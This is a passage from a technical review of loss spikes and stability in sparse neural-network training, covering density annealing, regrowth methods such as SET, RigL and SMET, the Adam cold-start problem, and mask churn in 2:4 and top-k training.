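But the length of the anneal also changes the learning rate. The sharkfin peaks when annealing ends, and the longer the anneal, the further the ordinary schedule has decayed by then. With the same setting for the ordinary schedule, the peak is 40% of the baseline's under the 80% schedule and 160% of it under the 20% schedule. The sweep over learning rates can compensate for the different peaks, but only by changing the rate in the dense phase too. So if large models do better with an 80% anneal, a lower peak learning rate could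 be part of the reason.

A longer anneal also gives the model more capacity during training. *The Journey Matters* bases its scaling law for sparse pretraining on the average number of parameters over the run. For a target density of 0.001, the average density is about 0.10 when the anneal takes 20% of training, 0.25 when it takes 50% and 0.40 when it takes 80%. A longer anneal might therefore lower the final loss because of this extra capacity, even if training is stable with both the shorter and the longer anneal. But it also leaves the model less time to adapt at its final density.

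The comparison with no annealing has the same difficulty. A model that starts at a density of 0.001 never drops in density, so a sharp drop can't explain any higher final loss. More likely, the model never had the extra capacity, or its early masks reflect random initial weights and are hard to improve later.

### Two abrupt drops that did little harm

OpenAI's researchers twice let density fall quickly and saw no obvious damage to the final model. The first time, a bug in the scheduling code made the embeddings, unembeddings and biases go from dense to sparse within relatively few steps in the middle of training, while the ordinary weight matrices followed their intended schedule. The embeddings turn each token into the vector that the network works on, and the unembedding turns the final vector into scores for the next token. Fixing the bug seemed to make the models very slightly worse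 in both capability and interpretability, so the researchers left it in.

This is evidence against a strong form of the claim, since the drop occurred in a partly trained network at the two places through which nearly all its information passes. But the embedding and unembedding are small. In an eight-layer model with GPT-2's usual proportions and a 2,048-token vocabulary, they together hold about 14% of the entries at width 256 and 4% at width 1,024. The dense bigram table also connects the current token directly to the output scores, which may have reduced the drop's effect. We can't infer from this result what would happen if every attention and MLP matrix became sparse equally fast.

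The loss may still have jumped when the bug took effect and then recovered during the rest of the run. Because the researchers kept the bug, their released models probably have it too, and the published training metrics for those models might show such a jump.

In other experiments, density fell rapidly over the first few training steps, and the models reached a similar final test loss. Gao and colleagues mention this when discussing compute, because a long dense phase would take a great deal of it in a much larger model. They don't give the number of steps, the density or how much the loss differed.

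This is hard to reconcile with their finding that annealing over a large part of training helps substantially. A few steps of annealing are almost the same as none, yet a run with no annealing reportedly does clearly worse. Perhaps the first few gradients give the model a much better mask than random initial weights would. Or the rapid runs may have used other settings that made up for the missing dense phase. With such a short anneal, the 1/√L0 factor is also constant for nearly the whole run, so the learning rate follows an ordinary warmup and decay. If the rapid runs matched the baseline, neither a long anneal nor the sharkfin's late peak is always necessary for a good final loss.

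Rapid early annealing is a weak test of stability because an untrained network's loss is already near that of random guessing, and removing its random weights can hardly raise it. An equal drop in density halfway through training would remove connections that the model had learned to use.

### Loss curves from pruned pretrained models

The closest experiments from 2026 start from pretrained models, so lowering density removes weights that are already heavily trained. Jang and colleagues trained each model for 4,000 steps, or about 524 million tokens. They lowered density along a cubic curve over the first 2,000 steps, updating the mask every 40 steps, and then kept the mask fixed. For comparison, they also removed all the unwanted weights at once and trained the rest for the same number of steps. Both methods ranked weights by the square of each weight times v, Adam's running average of its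 squared gradient.

In LLaMA-2-7B at a density of 0.1, the single cut caused a sudden, very large rise in the training loss, which the gradual version avoided. Further training reversed much of this rise, but the loss ended at 2.49, compared with 2.38 for the gradual version. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, was 14.11 with the single cut and 11.60 with the gradual version on the validation part of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

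The gradual schedule had a much larger advantage at low density. At a density of 0.3, the two versions differed in perplexity by only 0.01, while at a density of 0.01 they differed by 8.68. This is good evidence that a sharp drop in density disrupts a trained language model and that the lasting damage grows as fewer weights remain. A similar drop might do even more harm at 0.001, but this extrapolation applies best to models that are already well trained when the drop comes.

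The single cut also set its mask only once, whereas the gradual version selected from the remaining weights 50 times as training changed them. The early jump in loss must come from the cut itself, but a worse choice of weights could explain part of the difference at the end.

A second comparison shows more clearly that the more stable schedule does not always reach the lower final loss. Jang and colleagues trained OPT-125M, a model with 125 million parameters, with cubic and linear schedules of the same length. The cubic schedule removed more weights early and caused a larger initial rise in loss, but it produced the better model. WikiText-2 perplexity was 30.77 with the cubic schedule and 31.64 with the linear one at density 0.3, and 43.84 against 47.51 at density 0.1.

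Other comparisons of final performance also favour the cubic curve. In *Dynamic Low-Rank Sparse Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2025), it gave higher accuracy than a linear schedule when the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B at a density of 0.4. The difference was much larger in *Cyclical Pruning for Sparse Neural Networks* (2022), which pruned a small image classifier to a density of 0.01. After one pruning cycle, the classifier's accuracy was 62.7% with a cubic schedule, 47.6% with a linear one and 39.9% with an abrupt step. The cubic curve may do well because it avoids large relative drops in density at the end, but it also gives the model more training time close to its final density, and these results don't show which matters more.

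A gentle schedule doesn't guarantee stable training either. Zhu and Gupta used their cubic schedule to prune InceptionV3, an image classifier, to a density of 0.125. During pruning, its accuracy went through "a near-catastrophic degradation" and recovered almost as quickly. The effect was stronger at lower densities. The finished model still chose the correct label 74.6% of the time, compared with 78.1% for the dense model. Zhu and Gupta changed the mask at intervals, and any interval between 100 and 1,000 steps gave about the same final quality.

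*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) gives the sparsest stages even more training time than the plain cubic curve does. It divides the cubic curve into 32 cuts spread over 4,096 training steps, and the model trains for 8 steps after the first cut and 248 after the last. Halfway through the run, about 98% of the pruning is done, compared with 87.5% for a cubic curve spread evenly over the same number of steps. This is a sensible way to divide a fixed number of training steps if most of the difficulty lies in the last few halvings of the density.

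To test the claim in a model trained from scratch, one could lower the density to 0.001 along a linear curve in some runs and a cubic curve in others, with the same number of annealing steps, the same learning-rate curve and several seeds for each. If spikes appeared in the last few hundred steps of the linear anneal but not the cubic one, that would suggest the speed of removal causes them. A second pair of runs could keep the linear curve but delay the rise in the learning rate until several thousand steps after annealing ends. If the spikes were delayed too, the larger weight updates would be the more likely cause.

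## Loss spikes after connections are regrown in LLaMA models

Loss can also spike in a model whose density never changes. Xiao and colleagues traced the sawtooth loss in their dynamic sparse training runs to newly activated connections, whose first Adam updates are several times too large. Their ablations make this the clearest diagnosis of a loss spike in sparse language models so far. However, they trained models at densities of 0.1 to 0.5, at least 100 times the density of OpenAI's sparsest models.

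### How SET and RigL replace connections

Mocanu and colleagues (2018) introduced sparse evolutionary training (SET) in *Scalable training of artificial neural networks with adaptive sparse connectivity*. SET starts from a random sparse network. After each pass over the training data, it removes the active weights closest to zero and adds the same number of connections at random positions.

*Rigging the Lottery* (Evci, Gale and colleagues, 2019) proposed RigL a year later. RigL also removes the smallest weights, but it regrows the inactive connections with the largest gradients on the current batch, because these should reduce the loss fastest. The new weights start at zero, so regrowth by itself doesn't change the model's output, and any harm has to come from the updates that follow. Evci and colleagues also tried initializing the new weights randomly or with a small step along the gradient,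 but neither gave better results.

SET and RigL both save memory by storing nothing about inactive connections. SET never uses the gradients of these connections, and RigL computes them only when it replaces connections and can discard the gradients afterward. A regrown connection therefore starts without any record of its past gradients.

Regrowing connections did no visible harm in the early experiments. Mocanu and colleagues trained restricted Boltzmann machines, shallow networks that learn the distribution of their data, and found the sparse ones steadier than the dense ones. Their best SET model on a collection of handwritten digits had a density of about 0.01. Evci and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, at a density of 0.1. It labeled 65.8% of images correctly with a fixed random mask, 69.6% with SET and 72.0% with RigL, both of which change the mask during training.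 However, these researchers mainly used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, and none used Adam.

Xiao and colleagues applied SET and RigL to language models built like Meta's LLaMA, with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. They trained the models on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, using about 131,000 tokens per step and the Adam optimizer with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. By default, they replaced 20% of the active weights every 100 steps. The embeddings and the output layer stayed dense, and the other layers all had the same density.

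The attention and MLP matrices of the 240-million-parameter model hold about 205 million weights. At a density of 0.25, about 51 million are active, so each replacement removes about 10 million weights and adds 10 million others. A run of 20,000 steps has about 200 replacements.

### When the spikes appear

In the 240-million-parameter model at density 0.25, the loss jumped after every replacement with both SET and RigL, while the dense model's loss fell smoothly. The regular timing alone is good evidence that the replacements caused the spikes, because spikes from bad batches or an excessive learning rate would not be expected to recur every 100 steps.

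Xiao and colleagues then varied the settings for SET, again at density 0.25. The spikes grew when they replaced a larger share of the weights at once, waited longer between replacements, or trained larger models. They show these trends as loss curves but don't report the heights of the spikes.

Replacing a larger share of the connections causes more disruption because it introduces more new weights. Longer intervals between replacements also produce taller spikes, for less obvious reasons. Xiao and colleagues explain that longer intervals concentrate the changes into fewer, larger bursts, but if the share stays at 20%, a replacement after 300 steps is no larger than one after 100. More likely, the loss has longer to recover between replacements, so each spike starts from a lower point and stands out more. The remaining weights may also have adapted more closely to the connections they are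 about to lose. Taller spikes at longer intervals don't necessarily mean worse training, because there are fewer of them.

Higher learning rates probably don't explain why larger models had larger spikes. The dense models used a learning rate of 0.002 at 60 million parameters and 0.0005 at 1 billion. If the SET runs followed the same pattern, the largest model had the largest spikes despite having the lowest learning rate. The larger spikes may come from wider layers, where each neuron gains more new inputs at each replacement. If the new weights push the neuron's output in the same direction, the total change is larger. The researchers did not test this explanation.

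### Removal without regrowth

A replacement both removes old connections and adds new ones, and either could disturb the model. To separate them, Xiao and colleagues compared three versions of a single SET update at step 300, in the 240-million-parameter model at density 0.25:

- With ordinary SET, the loss spiked.
- When they removed weights but added none, it did not.
- When they added new weights but kept Adam's moments for them, the spike became much smaller or disappeared.

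Removal alone would have lowered the density from 0.25 to about 0.20 if the update removed the default share of weights. The model tolerated this because the lost weights were its smallest and the rest of the network kept training as before. Loss jumped sharply after sudden cuts in pretrained models, but those cuts removed up to 99% of the weights, and the models had learned to depend on them. At step 300, this model had seen only about 39 million tokens.

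Keeping Adam's moments, its record of past gradients, is the more informative test because the model still loses old connections and gains new ones, and only this record differs. Since the record accounted for most of the difference, poor placement of the new connections can't be the main problem.

However, the published curves for this comparison cover only steps 200 to 400 of one model. Removing weights might do more harm later in training, when the model has learned more. Xiao and colleagues also kept both of Adam's moments together, so their test can't show which one matters. Adam's formula suggests that v, the average of squared gradients, is the one that matters.

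### The Adam cold start

Adam's averages m and v both start at zero for a regrown weight. If its first gradient is g, they become

m = (1 − β₁) g  and  v = (1 − β₂) g²

Late in training, bias correction no longer scales these back up to g and g². Ignoring ε, the new weight's first step is therefore

α · (1 − β₁)|g| / √((1 − β₂) g²) = α · (1 − β₁) / √(1 − β₂)

With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, the first step is 0.1 / 0.0316 = 3.16 times the learning rate α. The gradient's magnitude cancels out, so even a connection with a tiny gradient takes a step this large, as long as the gradient is well above ε. The step is too large because, after one gradient, m has reached 10% of its eventual value but √v has reached only about 3%. Xiao and colleagues call this the cold start.

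Kingma and Ba (2014) derived this factor in *Adam*, the paper that introduced the optimizer, for a weight whose gradient had been zero at every earlier step. They also found that training often diverged without bias correction when β₂ was close to 1. A regrown weight is in nearly the same position as one trained without bias correction, because the correction has worn off by the time the weight is regrown.

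Xiao and colleagues derive only the first step, but the same formula shows what happens next. If the gradient stays constant, the step after n updates is

α · (1 − β₁ⁿ) / √(1 − β₂ⁿ)

The next table uses this formula with β₁ = 0.9 and no ε. The third column gives the root-mean-square step when the gradient, instead of being constant, keeps its size but changes sign at random. All the numbers are calculated rather than measured in a training run.

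| Updates since regrowth | Constant gradient, β₂ = 0.999 | Random signs, β₂ = 0.999 | Constant gradient, β₂ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.16α | 3.16α | 0.45α |
| 5 | 5.80α | 2.62α | 0.86α |
| 12 | 6.57α | 2.01α | 1.06α |
| 20 | 6.24α | 1.62α | 1.10α |
| 50 | 4.50α | 1.04α | 1.04α |
| 100 | 3.24α | 0.74α | 1.00α |
| Long after regrowth | 1.00α | 0.23α | 1.00α |

With a constant gradient and β₂ = 0.999, m builds up much faster than √v, so the steps more than double, peaking at about 6.6α at the twelfth update, before they start to shrink. Over its first ten updates, the weight moves a total of 55α instead of the normal 10α. After 100 updates, when the next replacement is due, its steps are still 3.2 times the normal size.

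Kingma and Ba give 3.16α as the upper limit on a step for these settings, but a constant gradient produces a larger step at the second update. The true limit is about 7.3α by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, so a constant gradient is close to the worst case.

Gradients with random signs are probably more realistic for weights that have trained for a long time. Such a weight normally moves by about 0.23α, so a new weight's first step is about 14 times as large. Real gradients fall between these two extremes. Xiao and colleagues also measured the updates directly at density 0.25 and confirmed that regrown weights moved further than the others.

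New weights make up only a fifth of the active weights but can dominate the update. Even if every old weight moves by the full α, the new weights contribute about 70% of the squared length of the first update, and about 90% of the twelfth if their gradients stay constant.

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. In *Adam on Local Time*, Ellis, Jackson and colleagues (2024) studied what happens when the training objective suddenly changes and gradients grow by a factor of k. For very large k, their formula gives the same curve as the constant gradient in the table. They reset Adam's step count at each change but kept the moments. On ten Atari games, this raised the score of one type of agent from 28.8% to 65.7% of human performance. The networks were dense, so the result supports the arithmetic but doesn't show that oversized steps cause spikes in sparse language models.

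The factor of 3.16 doesn't quite apply to the ablation at step 300, because with β₂ = 0.999, bias correction takes a few thousand steps to become negligible. At step 300, a new weight's first step would be about 1.6α, and with a constant gradient its steps would peak at about 3.4α. The loss spiked even though this first step was smaller and the learning rate α, which warms up over the first 10% of training, was still well below its maximum. If the cold start is the cause, the disturbance to the model should grow later in warmup, as both the learning rate and the factor increase.

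The formula also explains why the early work on SET and RigL, which used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, wouldn't have revealed this problem. That optimizer keeps a running sum of gradients and doesn't divide by v. With the usual momentum of 0.9 and a constant gradient, a new weight's first step is a tenth the size of its eventual steps.

Evci and colleagues used Adam in one experiment, with a small recurrent network that predicted text one character at a time. RigL beat the other sparse training methods there but did worse than gradual pruning, which removes weights without regrowing them. A cold start may have contributed to this result, but Evci and colleagues did not explain the difference, and the recurrent network differs from their image classifiers in many ways besides the optimizer.

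### SMET's warmup and learning rate

Xiao and colleagues call their solution Sparse Memory-Efficient Training, or SMET. By default it regrows connections at random, as SET does, but it changes the optimizer in three ways.

SMET gives each regrown weight its own step count, starting at zero, so that bias correction works as it does at the start of a run. This reduces the weight's first step from 3.16α to α. SMET also raises the learning rate of new weights linearly over their first 10 steps, which reduces the first step further, to 0.1α. Finally, it multiplies the whole model's learning rate by 1/√d, where d is the density. This factor is 1.4 at a density of 0.5 and 3.2 at 0.1. Gao and colleagues' rule has the same form, and the discussion of fixed masks covers the reasons for it.

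The gradual increase in a new weight's step size comes from the explicit 10-step warmup, not from the separate step count, which Xiao and colleagues describe as an implicit warmup. They base this description on an upper limit of roughly α√n for the nth step, but with a constant gradient, corrected steps are exactly α from the beginning. The limit also reaches about 3.2α by the tenth step, so it allows steps as large as the one SMET is meant to prevent. The published ablation always combines the explicit warmup with the separate count, so we don't know whether either would be enough alone.

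Together, the separate count and the warmup removed the spikes at density 0.25, both with random regrowth and with RigL's gradient rule. SMET still replaces the same share of connections, so the smooth curves support the diagnosis. Xiao and colleagues tried different warmup lengths in a 350-million-parameter model at density 0.2. Ten steps worked best, and longer warmups brought no further benefit. The warmup can be this short because of the separate count, without which updates would remain oversized for more than 100 steps.

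The replacement interval still mattered after the spikes were eliminated. Among intervals of 50 to 300 steps, 100 steps gave the best final result at every density tested. Shorter intervals may give new weights too little time to become useful, while longer ones leave fewer chances to improve the mask.

### Comparison with fixed masks

The next table shows the validation perplexity of the 350-million-parameter model after 20,000 steps, or about 2.6 billion tokens. Lower is better. "Warmup" means the separate step count and the 10-step warmup together.

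| Method | Density 0.5 | Density 0.3 | Density 0.2 | Density 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mask | 22.90 | 23.55 | 25.40 | 27.44 |
| SET | 24.71 | 26.38 | 27.87 | 28.96 |
| SET with warmup only | 22.52 | 24.08 | 25.59 | 27.67 |
| SET with scaled learning rate only | 24.79 | 25.05 | 26.53 | 28.20 |
| SMET (both) | 21.61 | 22.93 | 23.93 | 25.85 |
| RigL | 25.75 | 27.83 | 28.85 | 29.90 |
| SMET with RigL's regrowth rule | 22.52 | 24.01 | 24.78 | 26.50 |

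Without SMET's changes, SET does worse than a fixed mask at every density, and RigL does worse still. Evci and colleagues found the opposite order for image classifiers. At density 0.1, SET's perplexity is 1.52 higher than the fixed mask's, a difference of about 0.05 in the loss.

Warmup alone closes most of the gap between SET and the fixed mask. At density 0.5, it lowers SET's perplexity from 24.71 to 22.52, slightly better than the fixed mask. At the other three densities, it brings SET's perplexity to within 0.6 of the fixed mask's but not below it. So the cold start explains most of why SET did worse, but removing it does not make a changing mask clearly better than a fixed one.

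Without warmup, the scaled learning rate makes the result very slightly worse at density 0.5. At density 0.1, the scaled learning rate alone improves perplexity by 0.8, warmup alone improves it by 1.3, and the two together improve it by 3.1. A higher learning rate also enlarges the new weights' first steps, so it makes sense that raising it helps more when warmup keeps those steps small.

SMET beats the fixed mask by 1.3 at density 0.5 and by 1.6 at density 0.1, but this may not show that changing the mask helps. Xiao and colleagues scaled the learning rate only for the methods that change the mask, so the fixed-mask model apparently trained at the lower, dense rate. At that rate, SET with warmup and the fixed mask perform almost equally. A fixed mask trained at the scaled rate might also match SMET. Without this control, we can't tell how much of SMET's advantage comes from choosing better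 connections.

RigL's disadvantage also has more than one cause. RigL is worse than SET by 0.9 to 1.5, depending on the density, and its rule is still worse than random regrowth by 0.7 to 1.1 inside SMET, so most of the difference remains after SMET suppresses the spikes. Two other possible causes have little to do with Adam's moments. The gradient rule may select connections that happened to have a large gradient on one batch, and it may repeatedly regrow connections in the same parts of the network.

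Xiao and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that SET and RigL fall behind fixed masks especially at lower densities. SET's disadvantage is largest at density 0.3, at 2.8, and shrinks to 1.5 at density 0.1. The trend is clearer in a second experiment, which used Alibaba's Qwen-0.6B model and OpenWebText, another collection of web pages. There, SET was behind the fixed mask by 3.1 at density 0.5, 2.6 at 0.25 and 0.9 at 0.125. SMET was again the best method at all three densities.

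The spikes don't necessarily become smaller as density falls. A poor fixed mask does more harm when few weights remain, so the benefits of changing it may offset more of the damage from regrowth. But the figures are no reason to assume that this damage keeps growing towards a density of 0.001. They also lack error ranges and repeated seeds, so differences of a few tenths may not be meaningful.

### What changes at lower density

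Xiao and colleagues report no training results at densities below 0.1. The cold-start factor doesn't depend on density, so a new weight with empty moments would also take a first step of 3.16α at a density of 0.001. Whether that step would cause a spike depends on how sensitive the network is to it. In a matrix 2,048 wide, each row has about 205 active weights at density 0.1 and about 2 at density 0.001. One oversized weight can have little effect on a neuron with 205 active weights but completely change what a neuron with 2 computes. Sparser models also tend to need a higher learning rate, which makes every step larger. However, each neuron in a sparser model affects only a few others, so the disturbance may not spread far. Spikes at a density of 0.001 could therefore be larger or smaller than those at 0.25.

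The dense embeddings and output layer may also have helped, since every token passes through them and in these models they never lost or gained a connection. In the OpenAI models these layers are sparse too, so regrowing their connections could disturb all predictions at once. SMET remained stable when it replaced whole blocks of weights in the 1-billion-parameter model at density 0.1. With a block size of 32, perplexity was only about one point higher than with individual weights. This suggests that the method can remain stable under more concentrated changes to the mask, but not that it works with 100 times fewer weights.

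The mathematical argument for SMET's stability is narrower than the experiments. If K limits how quickly the gradient can change, an update Δ to the weights θ satisfies

loss(θ + Δ) ≤ loss(θ) + ∇loss(θ) · Δ + (K/2) ‖Δ‖²

The last term grows with the square of the step, so a step of 3.16α makes it 10 times as large as a step of α does, and a step of 6.57α makes it 43 times as large. Small steps for the new weights therefore limit how much they can raise the loss right after regrowth. But the bound is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that large steps raise the loss. It also covers only one update at a time, and Xiao and colleagues don't claim that it guarantees convergence over a whole run.

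They studied only Adam-based optimizers. The size of a cold start depends on the optimizer's formula, so the factor of 3.16 doesn't necessarily apply to others. For example, an optimizer that uses only the sign of the current gradient would have no cold start, because its steps are all the same size.

*Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* prunes LLaMA-2-7B to a density of 0.01 and uses SMET's optimizer warmup, but not its learning-rate scaling, for newly selected parameters. It doesn't test whether the warmup prevents regrowth spikes at that density, because it never regrows a removed connection. Instead, it trains small corrections to some of the remaining pretrained weights and regularly changes which weights receive them. A newly selected weight has no optimizer moments but already has a useful value, so its first steps adjust an existing connection.

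### Why dense moments may prevent these spikes

The OpenAI models probably avoid the cold start because Gao and colleagues kept Adam's moments for inactive weights too, although they did not test this explanation. Their procedure resembles the version of SET in which Xiao and colleagues kept the moments and the spike largely disappeared.

OpenAI's β₂ of 0.95 also helps prevent large steps. Even if a weight's moments started at zero, its steps would peak at only about 1.1α with a constant gradient, because both averages would grow at similar speeds and m would never be much larger than √v. The large ε of 0.1 would reduce the steps further if gradients were small.

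A record of past gradients helps less if the gradient changes a lot when the weight becomes active. According to the formula of Ellis and colleagues, a tenfold increase in the gradient would produce steps of up to 5.2α with β₂ = 0.999, even with dense moments, but only about 1.1α with β₂ = 0.95. Dense moments may therefore be less safe with β₂ = 0.999 than with β₂ = 0.95.

One more run could test this explanation. Xiao and colleagues used β₂ = 0.999 throughout. If the explanation is right, repeating their SET run at density 0.25 and changing only β₂, to 0.95, should make the spikes much smaller. If the spikes stayed the same, oversized first steps could not be the main cause, and keeping the moments must have helped in some other way, perhaps by giving new weights a better direction. Running SET with both β₂ values at a density of 0.001 would show whether the cold start matters there.

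Dense moments only address the size of a new weight's updates. Weights can still enter and leave the mask, at every training step in the OpenAI procedure and every 100 steps in these runs.

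## Masks re-chosen at every step: churn in 2:4 and top-k training

When the mask can change at every step, researchers learn little from the timing of a spike, so they measure how much of the mask changes. Many of these measurements come from 2:4 pretraining (density 0.5), which is attractive because recent NVIDIA chips can multiply 2:4 matrices up to twice as fast as dense ones. Gao and colleagues published no such measurements for the OpenAI models, so we have to infer from their update rule what probably happens near a density of 0.001.

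### Measuring mask churn

Suppose that m_t is the mask after step t, written as a list of D zeros and ones. Mask churn is the fraction of entries that differ from the previous mask:

r_t = ‖m_t − m_(t−1)‖₁ / D

In the earlier six-weight example, two entries changed, so the churn was one third. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) introduced this measure as the "flip rate" in *Accelerating Transformer Pre-training with 2:4 Sparsity*.

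Churn values at different densities are hard to compare because churn, r, can't exceed 2d at density d. It reaches that limit when every active weight is replaced. A churn of 6% at density 0.5 means 6% of the active weights are replaced in one step, but replacing the same share at density 0.001 gives a churn of only 0.012%. The share of active weights replaced, r/(2d), is a better measure for very sparse models.

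### Why a hard threshold makes the loss jump

In top-k masking, a weight just above the cutoff keeps its full value, while one just below it becomes zero. *S-STE* illustrates this with two weights, of which the model keeps the larger. The weights (1, 0.999) become (1, 0), while (0.999, 1) become (0, 1). Changing each weight by only 0.001 therefore removes one connection and restores the other at full strength. This switch may raise or lower the loss in a way the gradient does not predict, because the gradient describes only small changes under the current mask.

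The same paper tested this on GPT-2 models with 2:4 sparsity in their MLP blocks, using gradient descent on a small dataset without random batches, so bad batches can't explain the results. For a 124-million-parameter model, it computed the loss after each of the first 6,000 steps with both the old mask and the new one. The weight update nearly always lowered the loss under the old mask, but the loss often rose under the new one.

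They also compared the actual fall in loss at each step with the fall predicted from the gradient, this time in a model with 774 million parameters. The two matched closely in dense training. With hard masking, the loss often fell less than predicted, especially when the predicted fall was large. We would expect this if larger updates push more weights across the cutoff, and it is an early sign that the effects of churn and the learning rate are hard to separate.

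### Straight-through estimation and the SR-STE decay term

Most 2:4 methods store a full set of dense weights w and compute the model's output from a masked copy, w̃ = m(w) ⊙ w, where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The masking step has no useful derivative. The straight-through estimator, or STE, simply treats it as if it weren't there, and applies the gradient for w̃ directly to w:

w ← w − γ ∇L(w̃)

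where γ is the learning rate. Inactive weights also receive updates, but these can be misleading. Suppose an inactive weight has a stored value of 0.3. The model treats it as zero, so its gradient describes the effect of a small change around zero. The stored value may keep growing for many steps without affecting the output, and then enter the model at full size.

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Learning N:M Fine-grained Structured Sparse Neural Networks From Scratch*, suspected that these inaccurate updates made the mask unstable. They trained an image classifier with STE and counted the mask entries that had changed since the start of training. For comparison, they trained a dense version and computed the mask that pruning it would have produced. After both 1 and 10 steps, the mask had changed more with STE in every layer, and the difference grew over time. The STE model was also less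 accurate, but this comparison alone can't show that the mask changes caused this.

Their remedy, SR-STE, shrinks the stored values of inactive weights:

w ← w − γ (∇L(w̃) + λ (1 − m) ⊙ w)

The factor (1 − m) selects the inactive weights, and λ sets the decay strength. An inactive weight shrunk by the decay must grow further before it can displace an active one, so the mask changes less often.

Hu and colleagues found that this version did not reduce churn in BERT-base, a language model that fills in missing words. Churn fell when they moved the decay term into the gradient before Adam processed it. Adam then divides the decay by √v̂, so the decay is strongest on weights with small gradients. With λ = 6 × 10⁻⁵, the best value for their smallest GPT-2 model, an inactive weight of 0.05 adds 3 × 10⁻⁶ to its gradient. If this term is steady, it moves the weight by about 0.3% of the learning rate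 when √v̂ is 0.001, but by 30% when √v̂ is 0.00001.

This difference matters most when two candidate masks are almost tied. Hu and colleagues divided each matrix into 4 × 4 blocks of weights and compared the total magnitude kept by the best mask and by the runner-up. With plain STE, more blocks had both a very small gap and many flips. High churn may therefore come from the same few blocks switching back and forth rather than from training moving through many new masks.

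### How much churn is too much?

Hu and colleagues propose that in healthy training, churn rises early, while training explores different connections, and then fades to zero. They compare churn with that of a dense model, which they prune at each step only to measure how its mask would have changed. They call churn that stays above this reference a "flip rate explosion". According to *S-STE*, plain STE could keep churn at 6% throughout a transformer's training.

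The best evidence that churn itself matters comes from a translation model that Hu and colleagues trained with several values of λ and the same learning-rate schedule. Stronger decay reduced churn. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, was 24.98 with plain STE, up to 25.94 with decay, and 26.15 for the dense model, so the best setting recovered about four-fifths of the lost quality. The strongest decay did not give the best score, which suggests that churn can also be too low.

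However, besides changing the mask, decay shrinks the stored values that weights have when they later enter the model. The experiment measured final quality, so we can infer little from it about loss spikes. It also doesn't show that churn must fade to zero, which Hu and colleagues state as a hypothesis.

The best λ varied from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻³ across their models. To find a suitable value with little compute, they measured churn during warmup and looked for a λ that kept it between 60% and 95% of the dense reference. This range is a rule of thumb for density 0.5, and both the range and the pruned dense reference might be misleading at density 0.001.

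They also found that dense training at the start of a BERT-base run brought almost no benefit over SR-STE alone, while the same number of dense steps at the end helped much more. In the OpenAI experiments, by contrast, Gao and colleagues found that starting dense and annealing helped substantially. One possible reason for the difference is that 2:4 training keeps the values of inactive weights, so a poor early mask is easy to correct later. The OpenAI procedure discards these values, which may make the dense phase more important for choosing the mask.

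### Continuous pruning with S-STE

*S-STE*, written by three of the same researchers, replaces the hard threshold with a continuous function. In each group of four, it keeps the two largest weights but subtracts the third-largest magnitude from both. For example:

| Stored weights | Hard threshold | S-STE, before rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00, 0.50, 0.49, 0.10 | 1.00, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.51, 0.01, 0, 0 |
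| 1.00, 0.50, 0.51, 0.10 | 1.00, 0, 0.51, 0 | 0.50, 0, 0.01, 0 |

The third weight overtakes the second in both columns. With the hard threshold, a connection of 0.50 disappears and one of 0.51 appears. With S-STE, both connections are close to zero when they switch, so the model hardly changes. S-STE then multiplies each matrix by a constant to make up for the subtraction. It computes this constant once, at the start, because recomputing it during training made the constant grow and kept churn high late in the run.

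With the fixed constant, churn in a translation model closely followed that of the dense reference. Quality improved but remained below that of dense models. In the cleanest comparison, DeiT-small, a transformer that classifies images, labelled 77.7% of images correctly with hard masking, 78.8% with continuous pruning and 79.9% when dense. Removing the jumps closed half of the gap between hard masking and dense training.

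The results for language models are less clear. GPT-2 with 350 million parameters reached a validation loss of 2.690 with SR-STE and 2.713 with S-STE, compared with 2.618 for the dense model. The S-STE runs used 8-bit arithmetic and an approximate backward pass, which may have reduced their accuracy somewhat. At 774 million parameters, in a short 4,000-step test without the approximate backward pass, S-STE did better than SR-STE (3.433 against 3.474).

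Low churn isn't enough for a good result either. A larger rescaling constant usually produced more churn, so the translation model trained without rescaling presumably had relatively little. It scored only 25.28 BLEU, compared with 26.3 with rescaling, probably because the subtraction left its weights too small.

### Top-KAST and masks that settle too early

A mask that hardly changes can lock in a poor choice made at the start. Top-KAST, a method for training at constant density, deals with this risk directly. Jayakumar, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Top-KAST*, divide the weights of each layer into three sets by magnitude:

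- Set A contains the largest weights, which the model uses.
- Set B contains A and the next-largest weights. All of B receives gradient updates.
- Set C contains the remaining weights, which keep their stored values but receive no updates.

The extra weights in B are candidates for the mask. Weights that happened to be large at the start might stay in use simply because the others get too few updates to catch up, so Jayakumar and colleagues add an exploration loss that penalizes the size of the weights in B but not those in C. As the weights in B shrink, those in C can overtake them.

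The same penalty also guards against too much churn. The researchers expected weights just above and below the cutoff to trade places repeatedly at high sparsity, which would slow learning. They therefore penalize the candidates outside A more strongly than the weights in A, by a factor of 1/D, where D is the density of A. This factor is 10 at a density of 0.1 and would be 1,000 at 0.001, a density they did not test.

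Their experiments with ResNet-50 at density 0.1 show how much early exploration matters. All the inactive weights were candidates, and the researchers stopped updating them at different points.

| Candidates updated until | Images labelled correctly |
|---|---|
| never | 68.26% |
| step 5,000 | 72.05% |
| step 16,000 | 74.14% |
| step 32,000 (the end) | 74.65% |

The first 16% of training provided about 59% of the total benefit, and the first half provided 92%. So a mask can settle fairly early without much harm, but settling at the very beginning loses over six percentage points.

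More exploration can lower accuracy when few weights are active. The researchers also tried choosing the candidates at random instead of by magnitude, which they note makes the mask change more. Accuracy rose from 73.0% to 74.8% at density 0.1 but fell from 70.4% to 68.5% at 0.05. They attribute the drop to random selection taking too long to reach the useful weights when few are active. That problem would be much worse at 0.001.

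Jayakumar and colleagues also measured mask changes, by comparing masks 5,000 steps apart in a ResNet-50 run at density 0.2. The differences shrank as training went on. Only about 5% of the weights that started in C ever became active, mostly early in the run. This method misses any weight that leaves the mask and returns between comparisons, so these numbers can't be compared with the churn per step that Hu and colleagues measured.

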